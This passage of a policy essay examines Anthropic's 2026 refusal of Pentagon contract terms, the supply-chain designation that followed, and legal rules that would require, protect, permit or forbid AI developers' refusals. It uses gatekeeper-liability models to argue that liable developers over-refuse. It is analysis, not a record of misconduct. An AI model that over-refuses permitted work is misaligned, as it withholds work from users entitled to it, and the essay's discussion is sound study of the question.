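Google signed a classified agreement in April, according to The Information, a technology news site. The agreement reportedly allows use for any lawful government purpose. It says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted all lawful uses in February and has not published any limits. In May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

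These agreements suggest that the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to interpret them. If the Pentagon could promise OpenAI not to use the models for domestic surveillance, a similar promise to Anthropic would not have endangered its operations. The agreements are also consistent with Lin's view that the public quarrel mattered. But OpenAI accepted the basic principle of allowing all lawful uses and Anthropic did not, so the Pentagon could fairly say that it treated the companies differently because their offers differed.

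### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The designation put far more than the $200 million agreement at risk. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a rival's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

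Most of the predicted loss had not happened by August. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight, because her injunction had suspended the broadest measures in March. But the designation under Section 4713 stayed in force throughout, so Anthropic grew while shut out of defence contracts. MeriTalk reported that the D.C. Circuit described the danger as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused to pause that designation in April.

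The Pentagon was due to stop using Claude around the start of September, when the 180 days ran out. But in April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos, according to news reports cited by Lin. White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Anthropic at about the same time.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make the losses grow again. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely would go beyond what the ruling requires, much as banks' de-risking went beyond what the law required.

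The threat of a designation also makes refusal more expensive for the next developer. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million and a developer that refuses its terms has a 20% chance of a designation costing $2 billion. Refusing now costs $500 million on average instead of $100 million. A developer willing to give up as much as $300 million for its principles would refuse the contract without the threat but sign it under the threat.

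### Pressure to refuse and pressure to serve

American officials have more often pressed gatekeepers to *refuse* lawful customers. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, urged Visa and Mastercard to stop handling payments for Backpage, a site that carried adult advertisements. Both did, and a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop threatening the companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it. The Court held that officials may criticize a group but may not coerce companies into punishing it for its views.

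Hegseth pressed Anthropic to serve a customer it wanted to restrict and, when it declined, told other companies to shun it. Lin relied on *Vullo* in rejecting the government's claim that a dispute over business terms could not involve free speech.

A government that can punish refusals can also push a developer into granting private exceptions to its published policy. Contractors may already be getting more cautious. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* expects them to take more care about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, and its members have an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over suppliers. But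 Henderson, who has no such interest, raised much the same concern.

### Writing the terms into procurement rules and law

Hegseth's January order covers only the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft would also have stopped models from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It went further than the clause Anthropic rejected because it would have applied to refusals trained into a model as well as to limits in a contract.

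Under such clauses, a developer can sell to the government without limits or not at all. The rule is clear, and it stops suppliers from inventing rules for each agency. But it gives the government less reason to listen to a supplier with a specific, well-founded warning. A developer that knows its model misidentifies vehicles in heavy rain should be able to say so in the contract without losing all its other government sales.

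Some members of Congress have tried to settle the underlying questions through legislation. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and would generally require a person to authorize lethal force by autonomous weapons. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

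That history makes it harder for a developer to say what Congress wants. Lawmakers have plainly considered agencies' purchases of location records, but Congress has not clearly decided to permit them, since one chamber voted to restrict the practice and the other did not vote. Neither bill is specifically about whether an agency may run a model over records it already holds on millions of people.

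### What the refusal achieved

There is no sign that the refusal directly prevented any surveillance or any use of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied wanting either, and it had another supplier the same day. If it did want them, it would have had to find out whether OpenAI's limits blocked those uses, or turn to a company without such limits.

The indirect effects are easier to see but hard to credit to Anthropic alone. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days, while the press was comparing its terms with the ones Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's employees and customers were also objecting, and some might have done so even if Anthropic had accepted the terms. The dispute turned a contract negotiation into a public argument about two uses of AI that few voters had heard of, and Slotkin's bill covers both. Anthropic drew in courts and legislators, which Rozenshtein thinks companies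 can usefully do.

However, the case also produced an appeals court ruling that makes refusal riskier for other developers. If the full court leaves it in place, a developer with less money than Anthropic may accept terms that it would have rejected in 2025. The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which gave up a model that its own Secretary had praised. Other suppliers learned that an open disagreement about safety could end in a designation, so they have a reason to keep future disagreements to themselves.

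## Choosing the legal rule: require, protect, leave free or forbid refusal

Lawmakers could settle in advance some of the questions that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in court. The law can make developers pay for harm their customers do, which in practice requires them to refuse some requests. It can also protect developers that meet a set standard, leave developers free to serve or refuse, or forbid developers to refuse.

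### Requiring refusal through liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm a customer does with its model, however careful the developer was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Under a knowledge standard, it pays only if it knew of the misuse and did nothing. Economists often favour strict liability because a court then has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, the court must also decide how good the developer's filter should have been, and the developer knows more about that than a judge does.

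That reasoning was developed for people who do the harm themselves, and it works less well for gatekeepers. A gatekeeper raises its prices to cover its liability. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that the higher price may drive out only law-abiding clients. Suppose a developer has 100 customers for a specialist model. Five of them will each do $1 million of harm, and the developer cannot tell which. Strict liability costs it $5 million, so it adds $50,000 to each bill. If the model is worth less than that to 45 honest customers, they leave. The developer must then recover the same $5 million from the remaining 55, at about $91,000 each, and more honest customers leave.

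| Customers remaining | Liability per customer | Honest customers who then leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | 45 |
| 55 | $91,000 | 30 |
| 25 | $200,000 | 20 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | None left |

The five wrongdoers stay if misuse earns each of them more than $1 million. Otherwise they leave too, and liability prevents the harm by destroying the market. Langenbucher notes that Hamdani also allows for a third outcome, in which liability has no effect on the market. That could happen if every customer valued the service at more than the higher price.

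The spiral stops if the developer can tell wrongdoers from honest customers. Suppose it spends $2,000 checking each customer and finds four of the five wrongdoers without rejecting anybody honest. The checks and the remaining harm cost $1.2 million, or $12,500 for each of the 96 customers left. Hamdani accepts that liability encourages gatekeepers to monitor customers, so whether liability does more good than harm depends largely on how well they can monitor.

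Strict liability is unlikely to unravel the market for an ordinary chatbot. If 100 of its 10 million subscribers each do $1 million of harm, the cost is $10 per subscriber. But if a biology model has 2,000 customers and one does $1 billion of harm, the cost is $500,000 per customer, which most laboratories could not afford. Strict liability would therefore be hardest on honest users of the most dangerous models, who also have the fewest alternatives.

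### Why a liable gatekeeper refuses too much

Even if no customer leaves, strict liability can make a gatekeeper too cautious, because the gatekeeper pays for the harm but does not receive the user's benefit. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) gives the example of a company that hosts photographs for a website's owner. Each photograph is worth 200 to the owner, but one in ten infringes a copyright and does 1,000 of harm. Two filters are available, each costing 20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs, while Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the legal ones.

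| | Net value if the owner hosts the site and pays for the harm | Cost to a hosting company on a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A | 120 | 70 |
| Filter B | 110 | 60 |

The owner would choose filter A, which is also best for society. The hosting company chooses filter B, because it pays for infringing photographs that stay up and loses nothing when a legal one comes down. Yale University behaved similarly in April 2000. After the band Metallica sued Yale for letting students use Napster, a music-sharing service, the university promptly blocked it.

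Lower damages do not solve the problem while the fee is flat, since removing a photograph still costs the company nothing. Hamdani suggests that lower damages would work if the company received a tenth of the owner's revenue and paid damages of no more than 200. But his calculation compares only the two filters. A company that pays the full 20 for each check and gets a tenth of each photograph's value would do better with no filter, so the owner would also have to share the cost of checking.

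AI developers that charge per request lose a little revenue with each refusal. Those that charge a flat subscription lose nothing immediately and save the cost of computing an answer. Strict liability would therefore probably lead developers to over-refuse chatbot subscribers more than businesses that pay by use, though both groups can leave if refusals annoy them enough.

Hamdani also considers letting the state decide how much monitoring is enough, through either a regulator or courts applying negligence. A developer that meets the standard is not liable, so it gains nothing by refusing more uses. A regulator's rule gives developers more certainty at first, while courts may contradict one another. But monitoring technology changes quickly, and a written rule may be out of date by the time a court applies it. Developers that are unsure what a court will require are likely to do more than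 necessary, so negligence reduces over-refusal but doesn't eliminate it.

Under negligence law, courts also expect more monitoring as it gets cheaper. Until at least the late 1960s, American courts did not expect employers to search the whole country for a recruit's criminal record, because it cost too much. Such searches are now cheap, and an employer that skips one may look careless. As a result, people with old convictions find it harder to get work. An AI model can read people's conversations with AI very cheaply, so courts might come to expect developers to have a model read every conversation.

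A knowledge standard avoids this pressure, but it gives developers a reason not to monitor their users. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account because it monitored its users. Under a pure knowledge standard, a developer that monitored nobody would have been safer from a lawsuit. Hamdani would therefore use the standard only alongside a duty to monitor.

All of these standards require somebody to decide what counts as harm. If an agency lawfully traces a million phone owners, a court will usually find no wrong for which to hold the developer liable. A legislature could still require the developer to refuse, just as bars must turn away visibly drunk customers who could lawfully keep drinking at home. But legislators who object to phone tracking can normally ban it directly, and a ban would also cover agencies that use an open-weight model.

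### How much a gatekeeper should pay

After Enron, the law professors Frank Partnoy and John Coffee both concluded that reputation had not restrained auditors and that auditors should face a limited form of strict liability. They disagreed about how to limit it. According to Partnoy's *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (2004), Coffee would make an auditor insure its client's accounts up to a multiple, perhaps ten, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from that client. Partnoy would make the auditor pay a percentage of the damages the client pays. The auditor and client would negotiate the percentage, above a legal minimum, and publish it.

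The average audit fee in one study was $1.3 million. The table shows what an auditor earning that fee would owe, using ten times revenue for Coffee's limit and 5% for Partnoy's.

| Damages the client pays | Most the auditor pays under Coffee's limit | What it pays under Partnoy's |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $250,000 |
| $5 billion | $13 million | $250 million |

Coffee fears that liability set as a percentage could bankrupt auditors. He imagines an auditor that owes 10% of the loss when a company's shares fall by $50 billion in value. Partnoy replies that damages are usually much smaller than the fall in share value. Between 2000 and 2002, the yearly average settlement in such cases ranged from about $15 million to $24 million, excluding one settlement of $3.5 billion. He also objects that Coffee's limit gives auditors too little reason to prevent the largest frauds and discourages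 them from charging risky clients more. If the limit is ten times revenue, an extra $1 million in fees adds $10 million to the auditor's potential liability.

Coffee doubts that bargaining would produce high percentages. Only four large audit firms remain, so they might all offer the minimum, and managers planning a fraud would prefer an auditor with little at stake. Partnoy hopes that a published percentage would show investors how far an auditor trusts its client. He admits that nobody knows whether bargaining would raise or lower standards, so he wants a legal minimum.

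Neither formula works well for AI developers. If a subscriber who pays $240 a year uses a chatbot to plan a murder, Coffee's formula caps the developer's liability at $2,400. Partnoy's percentage depends on what the client pays in damages, and a penniless or anonymous user pays nothing. A lawmaker could apply the percentage to the harm itself, but that could bankrupt developers, which was Coffee's worry. Five per cent of a $100 billion disaster is $5 billion, which only the largest developers could pay.

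Langenbucher argues against even limited strict liability for firms that certify that AI systems comply with the law. The laws are new and vague, so these firms cannot predict what a court will demand, and insurance would be expensive. They would probably protect themselves by recommending more precautions than the law requires. They also see only part of a client's system, so someone else could often prevent the harm more cheaply.

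A scandal over breast implants shows how unpredictable such liability can be. The French manufacturer PIP had filled its implants with industrial silicone, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its production under an EU directive. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had done its duty, but French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits, which gives courts something definite to check.

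Langenbucher's gatekeepers are not developers. The argument about limited access is weaker for a developer, which built the model, can retrain it and can read every request on its own servers. The argument about vague standards is at least as strong, because experts still disagree about when a model should refuse a biologist. Under a vague standard, a developer may also put more effort into looking careful than into preventing misuse. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) lists this among the well-known flaws of such liability.

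### Protecting developers that meet a standard

Ball (2025) proposes a safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could voluntarily join one and meet a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by users' misuse of its models could not sue it under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. The protection would not extend to civil-rights or consumer-protection law.

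Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Competing private bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would certify the whole company rather than each model, because developers now adjust their models almost every week. The standards might cover resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and sharing information with the government.

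Such a safe harbour could reduce over-refusal. In the earlier filter example, 0.94% of flagged requests were harmful. If each harmful request does $5,000 of damage, a strictly liable developer expects to pay about $47 for every flagged request it answers, probably far more than it earns from answering. It will therefore refuse them all, even though refusing costs honest users about $99 per request. A certified developer can answer them without risking liability, provided the standard allows it.

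But a person harmed by misuse may then have nobody to sue. If a fraudster uses a certified developer's model to steal a pensioner's savings and disappears, the pensioner bears the whole loss. A lawmaker could reduce this unfairness by making certified developers pay into a compensation fund.

Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, as Arthur Andersen competed for Enron's. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but Langenbucher's warnings about new and untested certifiers apply to his plan. The best-tested remedy, Gujarat's random assignment of auditors, would be hard to combine with the plan because it would stop developers from choosing their certifiers.

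The bargain is also worth only as much as the liability it removes. Ball observes in his newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work* that American attempts to pass general liability laws for software have mostly faltered, but ordinary tort law may apply anyway. If courts seldom held them responsible for misuse, few developers would pay much for a certificate.

Some American laws protect companies from liability without requiring certification. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids certain harmful uses of AI, but it does not penalize a developer merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. Since 2005, a federal law has shielded gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. Ball's plan is better for the public than either law because developers would have to obtain certification in return for protection.

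Ball does not settle how to treat open-weight models, whose developers cannot guarantee safeguards after release. A certifier would have to exclude these developers or hold them to a different standard.

A certifier might also require developers to refuse a lawful use. Developers would then refuse it to keep their legal protection, and a private body would in effect have made law. A safe-harbour statute should therefore limit required refusals to unlawful misuse and let each developer decide whether to refuse lawful uses.

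### Leaving developers free

The law professor Eugene Volokh reverses the line from Spider-Man, arguing that "with great responsibility comes great power", because a company that has to answer for its customers' conduct has to watch and control them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spiderman Principle* supports this with cases from the early 1900s, when officials demanded that telegraph and telephone companies cut off suspected bookmakers, and sometimes prosecuted companies that did not.

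In *Commonwealth v. Western Union* (1901), a Kentucky court sided with the telegraph company, reasoning that a railway could not turn away a paying passenger whom its staff believed to be travelling to commit an offence. Common carriers, it said, "are not the censors of public or private morals". Some other courts disagreed. In 2007 the Supreme Court of California reasoned similarly when it refused to make landlords liable for renting to gang members. It feared that liability would lead landlords to turn away innocent families because of their ethnicity, clothes or teenage children.

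Volokh thinks companies mostly avoid policing their customers when nobody expects it, because policing costs money and leads to embarrassing mistakes, and each refusal brings demands for more. A rival can also win customers by promising not to judge them. Once the public expects every company to police its customers, that competition weakens, and the staff hired to do the policing may look for more of it to do. On The Volokh Conspiracy, he applies the argument to moral pressure as well as legal duties, so it also counts against urging developers to refuse lawful uses voluntarily. He accepts narrow duties that a legislature defines clearly, such as a ban on selling guns to felons.

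*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) challenges the economic case for leaving technology platforms free of liability. Spier and Van Loo write that platforms almost entirely escape responsibility for the harm they enable. Courts and legislatures feared that liability would discourage innovation, and assumed that the market already gave platforms enough reason to police bad actors. If that assumption is wrong, victims bear the losses when platforms are left free of liability.

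AI developers already have much of the power that worries Volokh. They monitor users and close accounts even though they have no general liability for misuse, so they would not behave like telephone companies if the law stayed the same. Liability would still give them a reason to police users more than they do now.

The telegraph comparison is also weak because a telegraph company delivers a message that the customer wrote, while an AI model may write the message. A firm that drafts a blackmail letter has done more than a firm that only delivers it. The difference matters less when the output is ordinary, such as a program that matches coordinates to addresses, and the harm depends on what the customer does next.

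### Forbidding refusal

Western Union had to serve bookmakers partly because it was a common carrier. Such a company must serve anyone who pays, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. The duty began with businesses such as ferries and inns, and American law later applied it to railways, telegraphs and telephones. The duty makes most sense for services that people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In return, a carrier is generally not responsible for the messages it carries.

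Banks are not common carriers, but the American government has moved them in that direction. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order against what it called politicized debanking, in which banks refuse customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful businesses the bank dislikes for political reasons. The order directed regulators to look for past cases, penalize banks where appropriate, and stop using "reputation risk", the danger of bad publicity from serving an unpopular customer, as a reason to criticize a bank.

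The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule on reputation risk that October. It would bar their own examiners from pressing a bank to drop a lawful customer over politics, religion or publicity. The rule would limit government pressure to refuse customers, but a bank could still make its own decision.

In January 2021, the OCC had adopted a stronger rule that required the largest banks to assess each customer individually, using quantitative and impartial standards set in advance, instead of excluding whole industries. It shelved the rule two weeks later, after the change of president. Florida passed a law with a similar test in 2023.

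Rules that forbid banks from refusing customers for political reasons do little for customers whom banks drop because checking them costs too much. A similar rule for AI developers would not help a small clinic that a developer turned away because of the cost of checking it.

The mildest duty the law could place on AI developers would forbid them to refuse customers for their political or religious beliefs. This would cause few safety problems, since a person's party is weak evidence of whether a request is dangerous. A rule like the OCC's from 2021 would require developers to judge customers individually by published standards. It would suit tiered access, where honest applicants now struggle to learn why a developer rejected them.

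A full duty to perform any lawful task would be much riskier, because the developer often cannot tell which tasks are lawful. In the earlier example, more than 99% of flagged requests came from honest users, so the developer could not show that any particular one was unlawful and would have to answer them all. If each harmful request did $1 million of damage, answering them all would allow $95 million of harm to save honest users about $1 million. Forbidding refusal while keeping liability would be even worse, because the developer would have to pay for harm that the law had not let it prevent.

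Such a duty might also violate the First Amendment. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites that expressed a message she opposed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer could argue that its model's answers are its own expression too, but winning that argument would make it harder to blame users for what the model wrote.

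### What the law demands now

American law mostly leaves the choice to developers. No federal statute makes them generally responsible for their customers' conduct, and the Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold companies liable for supplying a service that some people misuse. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued three platforms that the group had used. The Court held that the platforms had not aided the attack merely by failing to remove the group. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), it held that an internet provider was not liable for copyright infringement just because it kept serving customers it knew to be infringing. Neither case concerned AI, and state negligence law can be more demanding.

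Claims about a product's design have done better. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the maker of a chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide, partly on the theory that the app was a defective product. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the company was liable. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI is closer to gatekeeper liability because the user attacked other people, whereas the user in *Garcia* was also the victim.

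State laws add some specific duties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including misuse, and to report serious incidents, but it does not make them compensate victims. Another California law, SB 243, requires the operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and it lets injured users sue. This is a legal duty to refuse, but it covers only one clearly defined kind of content.

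The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from misuse. Langenbucher notes that the act gives victims no right to damages. They must turn to the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, and courts may presume that a product was defective if proof would be excessively difficult. A victim of a criminal's misuse still has to show that the model lacked the safety people could expect, because misuse alone does not make it defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in October 2025, leaving such claims to national law.

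### Matching the rule to the use

A duty to refuse fits best when a lawful-looking request has a hidden unlawful purpose, because legislators have already decided that the purpose is wrong. A negligence rule with a published monitoring standard, and a safe harbour for developers that meet it, would give developers a reason to look for misuse without making them refuse every suspicious request. Liability is not enough for capabilities that could kill thousands of people, since the damage might exceed everything the developer owns, so a regulator should set safeguards for those capabilities in advance.

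If lawmakers *never considered* a use, they have not decided whether it is harmful, so it is too early to require developers to refuse it or to forbid them from refusing. Lawmakers can leave developers free to refuse but make them disclose it. Hamdani proposes requiring internet companies to tell customers when they remove material or block a site. A similar duty on AI developers would have prevented Anthropic from hiding its limits on Fable 5. It would also help lawmakers learn which uses developers are refusing before they decide whether to legislate.

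By default, the law should also leave developers free to refuse uses that lawmakers have deliberately permitted, as long as customers have other suppliers. If only one or two developers can provide something that customers need, it would be reasonable to require them to judge customers individually by published standards. This would stop a developer from excluding a whole lawful industry without making it answer every request.

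When the user controls the law, a developer needs legal protection for refusing. Congress could amend Section 4713 so that a limit the supplier openly discloses does not count as manipulating a product. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, but it could not use the section to label a supplier a security risk for stating its terms. A government that wanted to abuse AI could repeal that change, so the protection would be more secure if the courts also based it on the First Amendment.
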